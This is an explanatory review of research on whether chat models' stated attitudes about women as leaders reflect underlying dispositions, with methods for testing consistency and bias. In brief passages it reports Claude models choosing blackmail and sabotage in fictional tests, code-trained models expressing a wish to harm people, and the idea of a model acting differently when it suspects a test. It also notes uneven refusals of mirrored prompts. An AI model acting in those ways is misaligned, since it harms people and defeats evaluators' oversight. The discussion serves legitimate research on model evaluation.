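# Whether a chat model's stated attitudes reflect its underlying dispositions, and how to test them

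## What does it mean to ask whether a chat model means what it says?

A chat model is a computer program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks in written conversation. It will state a view when asked, including on social questions like whether men make better leaders than women. People also use chat models to compare job applicants, draft references and plan work, tasks in which a view about men and women could affect somebody's career. Researchers have not yet settled how well a model's stated view predicts what it does in such tasks.

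In an early benchmark, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people". Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, gave the same model a planning task. GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, who were running a wedding workshop and a management workshop, and then suggested who should lead each. It tended to give management to Ben and weddings to Julia. One such choice would not contradict GPT-4's stated view, since Ben might happen to be the better manager, but a tendency over many trials is harder to explain that way.

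People's behavior can also differ from their stated attitudes. Bai and colleagues point out that Americans express strong support for equal opportunity at work but still treat groups differently when deciding whom to hire or help. The comparison with models has limits, because the human tests rely on reaction times and nobody knows how to compare those with a model's written output. It also raises questions about sincerity and consciousness that the experiments cannot settle. Experiments can address a narrower question, which is how well someone can predict what a model will do if they know only what it said about women and leadership.

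### How training shapes the answer

Developers build a chat model in two stages. First they take a neural network and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until it is good at predicting how a piece of text continues. To do this well, the network has to keep track of more than grammar. In an example from *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), Linda asks a former colleague to recommend her for a vice-president's job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, the network has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. The result of this stage is a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. It has no single view about women as managers, and would probably continue a 1950s office manual with the attitudes of that period and a feminist essay with feminist ones.

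The second stage is fine-tuning, the further training that turns a base model into a chat model. Developers format text as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and adjust the weights so that the assistant's replies come closer to what they want. The network learns partly by imitating example answers and partly through rewards, where raters compare several replies to one question and training makes the preferred kind more likely. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) summarises Meta's recipe for its Llama 3.1 models, which combines example answers with two uses of human preferences. In one, a second model learns to score replies as human raters would, and only the best-scoring replies go back into training. In the other, the chat model learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

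The raters can also be machines. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes a method in which a model, guided by written principles, picks the less harmful reply, so no human judges harmlessness. In the company's more recent procedure, Claude also writes training conversations and ranks possible responses, according to *Claude's new constitution*.

All this gives a developer direct control over particular answers. A company that does not want its model to agree that women are bad managers can write examples of disagreement, or instruct its raters to prefer disagreement, and training will make that reply more likely whenever the question comes up. The company can do this without checking whom the model would pick for a management workshop, and its tests may not check this either. OpenAI publishes a specification of how its models should behave, which its *Our approach to the Model Spec*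 calls a shared framework for training and evaluation. This is sensible, but it means that an evaluator who asks the obvious question has probably picked one that the training covered.

Still, the same weights produce every reply, so training on one kind of question can alter the answers to others. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave a questionnaire about the world in general to the base version of Llama 3.1 70B and to the chat version built from it. The base model scored within the human range on whether the world is good, safe and alive. The chat model scored significantly lower on all three, which Meta probably did not intend.

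### Attitudes, dispositions and values

A stated attitude is what a model says when someone asks it directly for its view. GPT-4's rejection of the statement about women managers is an example.

A disposition is a stable tendency to respond in a certain way across a specified range of situations, including ones nobody has tested. The standard example in philosophy is a glass that is fragile even if nothing ever strikes it. A model's disposition can be stated as a conditional of the form "in situations of type S, the model tends to do R". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) separates everyday words like "fragile", which leave the conditions unstated, from explicit descriptions like "disposed to break in response to being struck". The everyday words are vague. A fragile thing should break when struck, but it is unclear whether it should also break when twisted or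 shaken.

"The model is egalitarian about leadership" is vague in the same way. Here R is treating men and women alike as leaders. GPT-4 had this disposition if S covers only blunt questions about whether women manage badly, but not if S includes requests to divide workshops between a man and a woman. Unless S is specified, both the claim and its denial fit the evidence, so two researchers could publish opposite conclusions from identical data and no further experiment would show either to be wrong.

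The word "tends" also needs to be made precise. A chat model usually draws each reply at random from a range of likely ones, so an experimenter measures a rate. If P(R | s) is the probability of response R in a particular situation s, then ascribing the disposition means claiming that P(R | s) is high for nearly every s in S. An average over S is not enough, because an average of one half could come from a model that does R half the time in every situation, or from one that always does R in half of the situations and never in the others. The first model has no meaningful disposition, whereas the second has a firm one limited to certain situations, and a researcher would want to know which situations those are.

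Even a well-specified conditional can mislead. David Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions*, credits C. B. Martin with refuting the simple view that a thing has a disposition exactly when it would give the response if the stimulus occurred. Martin imagined a dead electrical wire attached to a device that makes it live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. Anyone who tests the wire by touching it will find current, although the wire is dead the rest of the time. A chat model that behaved differently when a prompt looked like an experiment would present the same problem. Packing material has the opposite effect, keeping a fragile glass from breaking without making it less brittle. A filter that blocks offensive replies could likewise hide a model's tendencies. One remedy philosophers have proposed is to include the interfering factor in the conditions ("breaks when struck without packing").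 For a chat model, that means stating which filters were running and what standing instructions the model had received.

A learned value is a disposition a model acquired in training that guides its choices beyond the kinds of question it was trained on. Philosophers dispute whether such a disposition should be called a "value" if there are no feelings or consciousness behind it. A less demanding notion is enough for prediction, and Lopez-Sola and colleagues adopt one for belief. On their account, a model believes something to the extent that treating it as a believer helps to explain and predict its behaviour.

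### Three hypotheses

When a chat model says that women lead as well as men, there are three broad possibilities. The answer may be a narrow response that appears only on questions like those in training. It may express a learned value, meaning a general disposition that also guides the model's choices. Or the model may have no stable attitude, and a differently worded question would have produced a different answer.

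Narrow responses do occur. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude models from choosing blackmail, sabotage and similar acts in fictional tests. Fine-tuning one model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving properly in scenarios much like the tests reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Better-written examples, in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics, reduced it to about 3%. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on scenarios of this type and almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did. The researchers suspect that where safety training does not reach, a model falls back on patterns in the text it first learned to predict. If they are right, a model with a narrow response on gender should lean toward the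 stereotype in situations its training did not reach, because so much of that text contains the stereotype.

The same experiments also offer some support for the idea that models have general dispositions. Kutasov and colleagues tried a different set of training conversations, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude only gives advice. Training on these matched the best results from the look-alike scenarios with about 1/28 as much text, and the resulting model did better on a wider assessment. Marks and colleagues explain this kind of transfer by proposing that training a model on a reply makes its assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply. They cite experiments in which models trained to write insecure code later expressed a wish to harm people. By the same reasoning, a model that learns to reject sexist statements should become more like an egalitarian,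 and should hand out workshops accordingly. But a cautious employee who knows what not to say in public would also reject those statements, and it is hard to tell in advance which of the two characters the training will favour.

Most of the evidence that a model may have no stable attitude comes from subjects other than gender. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Superficialism About Belief*, reports that ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs, sometimes eggs to waffles, and sometimes declined to choose. In *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 answered the same questions five times each, at a low randomness setting. More than half of the questions about which emoji went with a tweet drew inconsistent answers, while answers to mathematical problems stayed consistent. But several emojis may suit one tweet equally well, so this inconsistency is weak evidence that the models lack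 stable attitudes about gender.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found much more consistency. They asked models about the same case in 16 ways, such as a probability, a yes-or-no decision or a bet, and checked whether a single underlying degree of belief could account for all the replies. For the most capable models, it ranked the replies correctly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models did much worse. The questions covered factual matters, such as whether a patient has kidney disease, and a model that is consistent on those could still be erratic in what it says about managers. But the result does count against the idea that wording alone determines everything a strong model says.

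The hypotheses make different predictions for four kinds of test. The first rewords the question. The second, a word association test, has the model pair words with groups and measures how closely the pairings follow a stereotype. The third, a behavioural check, gives the model a task in which it decides or acts, and compares its choices with what it says. The fourth puts the model in a situation unlike anything in its training.

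| Hypothesis | Rewording | Word association | Decisions | New situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow response | Answer holds while the question is recognisable, and weakens once it is disguised | Pairings follow the stereotype | Steady lean towards the stereotype | Agreement with the stated view fades as training gets more distant |
| General disposition | Answer holds in any wording with the same meaning | Pairings nearer to balance | Swapping the names changes nothing | Stated view still predicts the choice |
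| No stable attitude | Answer moves with wording and order | Pairings change from prompt to prompt | No steady lean; incidental details decide | One situation gives no guide to the next |

The workshop result looks most like a narrow response, though the models tested are now more than two years old. Word association separates the hypotheses least well, because a model can know a stereotype without acting on it. Bai and colleagues themselves say that a model with no bias might be unable to recognise stereotypes.

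A model's choices can also follow a consistent pattern even when its explanation of them is unreliable. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software packages that differed on four qualities. A simple statistical rule fitted to each model's earlier choices predicted about 80% of its new ones, but the quality the model named as decisive matched the one the rule identified only 61% of the time.

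### Why gender and leadership

Role congruity theory, set out in Eagly and Karau's *Role congruity theory of prejudice toward female leaders* (2002), is psychologists' standard account of gender bias about leadership. In this account, people expect women to be caring and leaders to be assertive, and the mismatch leads to two kinds of prejudice. People see women as less promising candidates for leadership, and they judge the same leader-like behaviour less favourably when it comes from a woman. A researcher can test a model for the first by having it choose among candidates, and for the second by having it rate identical conduct under a man's and a woman's name.

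The findings on people are detailed enough to compare with a model's choices. *Are Leader Stereotypes Masculine?* (Koenig et al., 2011) pooled studies from three research traditions and found that people picture leaders as masculine, though less than in earlier decades and less in education than in other fields. A model that had absorbed this stereotype should therefore favor men more when picking a chief executive than when picking a head teacher. *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (Han, Cui and Yasseri, 2026) cites meta-analytic evidence that women and men are equally effective leaders overall, so accuracy would be a poor justification for favoring men in every leadership role.

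Psychologists have also produced usable materials, including word lists that contrast "leader" and "command" with "supporter" and "advocate", but these are public, so a model may have seen them in its training data. Developers also have good reason to train models on blunt questions about sexism, so a chat model's direct answers on this topic are probably among its most heavily trained replies.

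## What do chat models say about women and men as leaders?

Chat models almost always deny that men make better managers than women. Most also deny that women make better managers than men, but less strongly. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put both claims to ten models from American, Chinese and European developers, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.2.

### How the test works

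One statement was "Male managers tend to be more effective than female managers". The other was the same with "male" and "female" swapped. Researchers use such pairs, called mirrored items, because a reply to one statement is hard to interpret alone. A model that rejects the first statement may favour women, treat the sexes as equal, or reject sweeping statements of any kind. Of these, only a model that favours women should accept the second statement.

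Each model received each statement 30 times in each of 12 languages, for a total of 360 replies per statement, and the instructions around the statement varied at random. The researchers turned off the models' own randomness, so the repeats mostly show whether a reply stays the same when the instructions change slightly. Every statement also came with a brief justification, so a model may sometimes have objected to the justification rather than the comparison.

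The models had to choose among "strongly agree", "agree", "disagree" and "strongly disagree", a forced-choice format with no neutral answer and no option to abstain. A model that rates men and women as equally effective cannot state this directly, so the accurate response is to disagree twice.

Many replies did not follow the format, so a separate language model labeled each one as strong agreement (+2), agreement (+1), neutral (0), disagreement (−1) or strong disagreement (−2). It used the "strong" labels only when the reply contained an intensifier such as "absolutely".

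If m is a model's average score on the pro-male statement and f its average on the pro-female one, then

overall score = (m − f) / 2.

The minus sign puts both statements on one scale, where a positive score means the model's answers favour men and a negative score means they favour women. The score falls when the model disagrees that men are better or agrees that women are better.

### What the models answered

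GPT-5.2 strongly disagreed with the pro-male statement all 360 times, for a score of −2.00. It also disagreed with the pro-female statement, with an average of −0.98, roughly a plain "disagree". The published figure for that statement is +0.98 because the researchers had already flipped the sign of that column. The published overall score confirms this, since it is −0.51, which equals (−2.00 + 0.98) / 2. If GPT-5.2 had agreed with the pro-female statement at a level of +0.98, the overall score would have been (−2.00 − 0.98) / 2, or −1.49.

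The table gives the results for nine of the models with the original signs restored.

| Model | "Men more effective" | "Women more effective" | Overall score | Neutral replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −2.00 | −0.98 | −0.51 | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | −1.80 | −0.85 | −0.48 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −1.82 | −0.89 | −0.47 | 7% |
| Kimi K2 | −1.79 | −0.88 | −0.46 | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −1.72 | −0.94 | −0.39 | 8% |
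| Mistral Large | −1.21 | −0.43 | −0.39 | 7% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | −0.94 | −0.34 | −0.30 | 41% |
| MiMo V2 Flash | −1.34 | −0.77 | −0.29 | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.17 | −0.80 | −0.18 | 11% |

The tenth model was Meta's LLaMA 4 Maverick. Its published overall score does not match its two component scores and is the same as Mistral Large's, so the overall score is unreliable.

All nine models in the table rejected both statements on average, and all nine rejected the pro-male one more strongly. But Guey and colleagues describe the result as a preference for female managers that includes "partial endorsement" of the pro-female statement. Their own statistics are evidence against that description. The overall effect size they report for GPT-5.2 (the average score divided by the standard deviation) is only −0.33, which fits sign-adjusted scores near −2 for one statement and +1 for the other. If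 GPT-5.2 had endorsed the pro-female statement, the scores would be near −2 and −1, and the effect size would be about −2.4. The researchers also treat the same column as sign-adjusted when they discuss the four-day week.

GPT-5.2's neutral replies must all have been to the pro-female statement, where they made up about 12% of the total. Given the published average and spread, about 78% of its replies to that statement must have been "disagree" and 10% "strongly disagree", with almost no agreement. By the same arithmetic, Claude Sonnet 4's replies to the statement were about 89% "disagree" and 11% neutral. Mistral Large is a partial exception. It agreed that women are more effective in roughly a fifth to a quarter of its replies by this calculation, so "partial endorsement" is a fair description of that model.

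GPT-5.2's apparent lean towards women comes almost entirely from the difference between "strongly disagree" and "disagree". If the two counted the same, its overall score would shrink from −0.51 to about −0.06. The difference in emphasis is real, and no language reversed the overall direction, but it is much weaker than a belief that women manage better. Guey and colleagues also present their result as a replication of résumé experiments in which models favoured female candidates, but disagreeing with both claims is quite different from choosing a woman.

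On the same test, GPT-5.2 expressed a consistent preference for remote work. It agreed that remote work is more productive than office work (+0.97) and disagreed with the reverse (−0.91). But when asked whether organisations benefit more from hiring younger or older workers, it again rejected both claims, at −1.47 for younger workers and −0.91 for older workers.

### Refusals and neutral replies

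GLM-4.7 Flash has one of the weakest overall scores in the table, but 41% of its replies were neutral and counted as zero. Leaving them out would move its score from −0.30 to about −0.51, close to GPT-5.2's. The choice of score therefore determines whether GLM-4.7 Flash appears to lean less than the other models or only to take a side less often.

An overall score of zero is even harder to interpret, because a model would get it by refusing every question, strongly agreeing with both statements, or strongly disagreeing with both. To help distinguish these cases, Guey and colleagues publish the share of neutral replies and a separate score for each statement. Their neutral label still combines outright refusals, remarks that the matter is subjective, and replies that give both sides. They accept that some of these may reflect a safety rule and others real neutrality, and they suggest making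 refusal a separate category.

Refusals matter more when the prompt asks for an argument. Jeung, Jeon and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Still Exhibit Bias in Long Text*, had five models write essays from prompts such as "Why are women better leaders than men?" and from the same prompts with the groups swapped. An essay scored 2 if it strongly favoured the group named as better, 1 if it mildly did, 0 if it was balanced, and −1 if it argued for the other group. They measured bias as the average score for essays on one side minus the average for essays on the other. In one example, GPT-4 rejected a prompt that presented men as better at problem-solving but answered a similar prompt that favoured women. A refusal scores 0, so this method detects bias when a model refuses one prompt and takes a side in its counterpart, but not when it refuses both. LLaMA 3 declined most comparisons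 by sexual orientation, and nearly all of its scores there were 0.0, the same as for a model that had written balanced essays throughout.

Writing such an essay is also weak evidence of an attitude, since the user asked for it, and a debating coach could write one without believing it. The uneven refusals are more interesting because a model treated two requests of the same form differently, in the same direction as the later finding that models reject the pro-male statement more strongly.

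### What a "no" can express

A model that denies that men manage better than women may be expressing a factual belief that male and female managers are about equally effective on average. It may instead be expressing a moral view that claims of male superiority are unfair or harmful, regardless of the data. Or it may be following a policy of not ranking groups of people by ability, which requires no view about managers.

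These three possibilities differ in what else they predict. A factual belief should respond to evidence and allow for differences between kinds of workplace. A moral stance should be less sensitive to evidence and produce stronger opposition to claims that repeat an old prejudice. A policy against ranking people should apply to age as well as sex, but not to office work.

The replies to the mirrored items fit a mixture of a policy against ranking people and a moral stance. The policy explains why GPT-5.2 rejected both claims about managers and both claims about age, yet ranked remote work above office work. It does not explain why the pro-male statement drew the stronger rejection, but a moral stance does. A purely factual belief could also explain that difference. A model that believed women and men were exactly equal would disagree equally with both statements, but a model might instead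 believe that the evidence slightly favours women.

Another topic in the same test suggests that a model can answer firmly without much evidence. GPT-5.2 agreed at +1.71 that job candidates with a gap in employment perform as well as those without one, and rejected the opposite claim at −1.85. Both scores are close to the ends of the scale. Guey and colleagues know of no published study that has established whether such candidates perform equally well once hired. GPT-5.2's confidence probably came from something other than research findings, perhaps a general inclination to defend people whom employers treat unfairly. Its certainty in rejecting the claim about male managers could have the same origin.

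On that topic, models could affirm that candidates with gaps are equal to others, but the gender items included no statement that male and female managers are equally effective. Agreement with such a statement would have been more informative than two disagreements, because a model that merely avoids comparing groups would have no reason to agree.

### What research finds about leaders

The evidence on real leaders makes the direct question even less revealing. A 1995 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, by the psychologist Alice Eagly and colleagues found that women and men are equally effective leaders overall. But Han and colleagues report that its results varied by setting, with men receiving better evaluations in male-dominated and masculine-typed fields and women doing better in areas such as education and social services.

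"No" is therefore an accurate answer to the general question. A model would reject both mirrored statements if it had no attitude to women but remembered the research literature well, if it were firmly committed to equal treatment, or if it had learned only the approved reply. An observation supports one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more probable under the first. Here P("no" | general disposition) and P("no" | narrow response) are both close to 1, so the answer is barely evidence for one hypothesis over the other.

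Asking a model directly whether men are better managers is more useful for detecting a possible bias than for ruling one out. A "yes" would contradict the pooled evidence and, very probably, go against the model's training, so an evaluator would have good reason to look at its other behaviour.

Asking about differences between settings is a slightly harder test of the factual belief. A model that has learned the findings and answers from them should be able to explain that evaluations of male and female leaders vary by field. It should also interpret those evaluations cautiously, because the mismatch that role congruity theory describes can lower a woman's rating even when she performs as well as a man. The pooled studies give little support to the claim that one sex leads better, but they do not prove that men and women perform equally well in every setting.

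### What developers ask for

Developers' written policies make all three readings of "no" plausible. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises honesty as including being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about, and care as including following relevant social and professional norms. Both values support answering "no" to the question about male and female managers, since honesty favours reporting that the sexes come out about equal and professional norms discourage disparaging women at work. A model could answer "no" for either reason, and the answer would not show which one applied.

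Other passages in OpenAI's Model Spec bear on whether a model should offer opinions at all. The October 2026 edition includes a warning, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, against a model that undermines human agency by "substituting its own judgment". Mowshowitz found this edition similar to its predecessor in philosophy and in practice. An earlier revision, which OpenAI announced in August in its *Model Release Notes* (2026), clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises", a description that fits the question "why are men better leaders?". OpenAI has also tried to discourage blanket refusal, writing in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, its announcement of the February 2025 edition, that AI should let people explore and debate "without arbitrary restrictions".

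OpenAI also has a commercial reason for caution. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) listed protecting its licence to operate from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals. A chatbot that told users women were poor managers would cause that kind of harm.

OpenAI's stated ambition goes beyond avoiding such harm. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company writes that models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. That is close to asking for a learned value rather than a stock reply. But the Model Spec describes an aim, which Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call "a north star" towards which OpenAI keeps adjusting its systems. The company built a set of tests to measure how closely its models follow the Model Spec.

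Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude with OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action, and thinks the October revision may have widened the gap. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 were hard to tell apart on the mirrored items, although a model trained towards a fair-minded character might be expected to answer differently from one trained to follow rules about fairness. Both models are older than the current documents, so this result doesn't test either approach, but it suggests that the direct question is too easy to separate them.

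## Does the answer survive rewording and the signs of a test?

When a model rejects the statement "men make better managers than women", it may be responding to the claim or only to that familiar sentence. One check is to reword the claim and measure paraphrase consistency, which is how often the model gives the same answer to different wordings with the same meaning. If consistency is low, there may be no stable attitude behind the answer.

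### Measuring consistency

A researcher takes an item such as "Men make better managers than women", with the options "agree" and "disagree", and writes variants that should get the same answer. The mildest variants use synonyms, as in "Men are more effective managers than women". Others negate the statement ("Men do not make better managers than women") and reverse the scoring, so agreeing with the negation counts as disagreeing with the original. This reveals whether a model tends to agree with whatever it reads. Unlike a pair of mirrored items, a statement and its negation cannot both be false, so a model that rejects both has contradicted itself.

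Other variants keep the statement the same and change how the model has to answer. The researcher can list "disagree" before "agree", label the options 1 and 2 instead of A and B, or remove the options and ask for a paragraph, which a person or a second model then classifies as agreement or disagreement. The benchmark in *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) combines several of these variants. For each social media post by a politician, the model answers five direct questions about its stance and writes a reply and a comment.

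Before comparing answers, the researcher has to match each option label to what the option said. If "agree" was option A in one version and option B in another, a model that picked A both times changed its answer. Repeating the original wording also helps, because some answers would differ by chance even without rewording. Many studies avoid this variation by turning off random sampling.

The simplest score is the share of variants that received the most common answer. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, call this the consistency ratio. A stricter score, pairwise agreement, is the chance that two variants picked at random received the same answer. If n_y of the N variants received answer y, then

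pairwise agreement = Σ n_y(n_y − 1) / [N(N − 1)],

where the sum runs over the possible answers.

Suppose a model is given ten versions of the item about managers, and after reverse-scoring, eight of its replies count as disagreement and two as agreement. The consistency ratio is 0.8, while pairwise agreement is (8×7 + 2×1) / (10×9), or about 0.64. Both numbers describe the same ten replies, so it matters which one a paper reports.

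Neither score allows for a model that says "disagree" to nearly everything. Cohen's kappa does. It compares two wordings over many items and subtracts the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of items the model answered the same way in both wordings. p_e is the share that would match by chance if the model kept its proportions of "agree" and "disagree" in each wording but assigned them to items at random.

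Suppose a model answers 100 statements about leadership in two wordings. It disagrees with the same 85 both times, agrees with the same 5, and switches on the other 10, five in each direction. The observed agreement, p_o, is then 0.90. In each wording the model disagreed with 90 statements and agreed with 10, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.9×0.9 + 0.1×0.1 = 0.82, and κ = 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. The 90% agreement is much less impressive than it looks, because random answers in the same proportions would agree about 82% of the time.

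If the model had rejected all 100 statements both times, p_e would be 1 and kappa would be 0/0, which is undefined. Chat models will probably reject every item in a list of sexist statements about women and leadership, so the researcher also has to include statements that the model should accept, such as that women and men are equally effective managers.

### Early results: spinning arrows and steady answers

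Most of the evidence comes from political and general value questions. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions on subjects from taxes to religion. It offers four degrees of agreement and no neutral option. They left the propositions unchanged and varied only the question that introduced each one, using ten versions such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition" and "What is your view on the following proposition".

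With these small changes, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral 7B, a small open model, did so for 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when the prompt asked for its thoughts, but disagreed when the prompt asked for its view. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart, but each moved within it by more than the distance between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's positions on the chart.

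Röttger and colleagues then removed the options and asked for opinion pieces, blog posts and similar texts that took a clear stance. The majority answer changed from agreement to disagreement on 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, and never changed in the other direction. Random answers would have changed in both directions, so either the multiple-choice format probably biased these models towards agreement or the free-text format biased them towards disagreement.

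Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Tropes*, saw a similar pattern in Llama 3, which agreed more often when it had to pick an option. The 156,240 responses they collected from six models also included written justifications. When they grouped sentences by meaning, similar justifications recurred across prompts, even where the stances differed. A model's arguments may therefore be much more stable than its stances, although the grouping kept only about 5% of the sentences.

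The Röttger result is a poor basis for generalising because it comes from two old models answering under unusual pressure. The researchers chose GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B for the rewording experiment because these two gave the most usable answers, and they got those answers with a prompt saying that the user would lose their job if the model did not pick an option. The two versions of GPT-4 they tried almost never complied with such prompts.

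Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, tested mostly larger models, including GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, and reached a more favourable conclusion. They wrote about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics in four languages, with GPT-4 doing most of the drafting. Their score compares the probabilities that a model gives to "supports" and "opposes" in each version of a question. It is 0 if the probabilities never change and about 0.46 if the model switches completely between sides. On controversial American topics, the large models were at least as consistent as people who answered the same questions.

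Inconsistency varied greatly by topic. Llama 3 had an inconsistency score of about 0.4, close to the maximum, on related questions about euthanasia and 0 on related questions about women's rights. The women's rights result is the closest this literature comes to the topic of women as leaders, and it suggests that a model's egalitarian answers will hold up well when the wording changes.

### Newer studies of surveys and values

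Later studies found that how a prompt presents the answers often matters more than how it words the question. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave 180 international survey questions to five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. They reversed the order of the answer scale, or had the model reply with a number instead of the words of the option. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers often moved by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the countries in the survey. A researcher comparing a model with national averages could therefore reach a different conclusion about which country it resembled just by reversing the scale.

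The same researchers also tried an indirect test. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting cultural tones, and the five models said which version they preferred. One pair of tones was "masculine" and "feminine", which in cross-cultural psychology refer to competitive and caring values, regardless of the applicant's sex. Preferences between these two tones changed significantly when the models had to give reasons before rating, and also when they rated each letter separately instead of comparing the two. Changing the number of points on the scale had no significant effect, and neither did asking the model to play a career coach instead of a hiring manager. Indirect tests evidently need robustness checks as much as direct questions do.

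The method used to read a model's answer can also change that answer. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods on 206 questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, using models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The methods used the probability of the option's letter, the probability of the whole option, or the text the model wrote. Under all three, answers shifted with the style of the prompt and with the order and labels of the options. Scoring the whole option gave the steadiest answers on average, and larger models were steadier under every method. Some models put most of their probability on the letter A with a space before it, which the software treats as a different symbol from A without a space. Reading the wrong symbol could change the answer to more than half of the questions.

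Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, varied two settings that papers often mention only in passing: whether the model explained itself before giving a score, and whether the software always picked the most likely next word or chose at random among likely ones. When a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model explained itself and the software chose words at random, the mean squared difference between its answers and the average American answers was 0.022, about the distance between two Western countries. When the software always picked the most likely word, the difference rose to 0.188, well above the 0.069 between Germany and Iran.

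Libovický also tested whether a model's answers correlate with each other as people's do. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may also be more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický treated each conversation with a model as one respondent and compared the whole pattern of correlations with that of real populations. The Mistral setup that came closest to American averages had a pattern 1.62 away from the American one, on a measure where real populations differ from each other by 0.64 to 0.95. A model can therefore match people on individual questions without having the connected set of views that would normally produce those answers.

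Kamal and colleagues compared opinion questions with factual ones, using models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The table gives the average consistency ratio for each kind of change.

| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms for single words | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
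| Reworded instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| New option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| New layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| New option order | 0.485 | 0.328 |

Rewording the questions had little effect, and answers to opinion questions were almost as stable as answers to factual ones. The gap in stability widened when the labels, layout or order changed. This makes sense if a model relies more on incidental cues when a question has no correct answer.

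The figures for option order seem suspiciously low. With four options the ratio cannot fall below 0.25, so 0.328 is close to the score of a model that ignored the options' content. The factual questions include school science items, which models of these families usually answer correctly, and they should do so wherever the correct option appears in the list. Kamal and colleagues explain how they converted new labels back to their original meanings, but they are less explicit about doing this for reordered options on opinion questions. If they compared some of those answers by letter instead of content, a perfectly consistent model would have appeared inconsistent.

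Other evidence on order is mixed. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, shuffled the options for 43 models and found the answers largely unchanged in all but the smallest. But the base version of Mistral Nemo chose whichever of "support" and "oppose" came first on every policy question, so its answers had nothing to do with policy.

Aldahoul and colleagues asked models to answer 92 American policy questions while pretending to be a voter. As their main robustness check, they changed the verb ("imagine", "state", "indicate"), dropped the pretence, or told the model to answer as a language model. Agreement between the original and reworded answers averaged a kappa of about 0.7, and was about the same without the pretence. When told to answer as language models, several models refused, but those that mostly kept answering still had an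 average kappa above 0.6. The researchers conclude that the positions are "essentially invariant" to the choice of verb.

### Why the findings differ

Part of the conflict comes from how contradictions were counted. Röttger and colleagues counted a proposition as contradictory if even one of ten wordings put the model on the other side, and by that rule GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of 62 propositions. Its flips were concentrated on a minority of propositions, so it was very steady on most of them and quite unsteady on the rest. But a model that gave its usual answer more than 95% of the time on every proposition could have produced the same count. If each wording had an independent 4.5% chance of flipping the answer, the chance of at least one flip in ten would be 1 − 0.955¹⁰, or 37%, and 37% of 62 is 23.

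A kappa of 0.7, however, is weaker agreement than "essentially invariant" suggests. If support and opposition were equally common and no model refused, it would correspond to 85% raw agreement, so about 14 of the 92 answers would change between wordings. The average also covers only the 33 models that took a position on at least half of the items under every framing, which excludes the models that the framing affected most. The two results are much closer than the researchers' descriptions suggest.

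The remaining differences have more to do with the models and the kind of change. Large models answer more consistently than small ones in the studies by Moore and by Shen, and GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B were weak models even by the standards of 2024. But Khan and colleagues found large format effects even in some of the biggest models of their day. They changed how the models had to answer, whereas Aldahoul and colleagues mostly changed the instruction, which the table above suggests affects answers less. A neutral option can matter even more, sometimes removing an apparent preference altogether.

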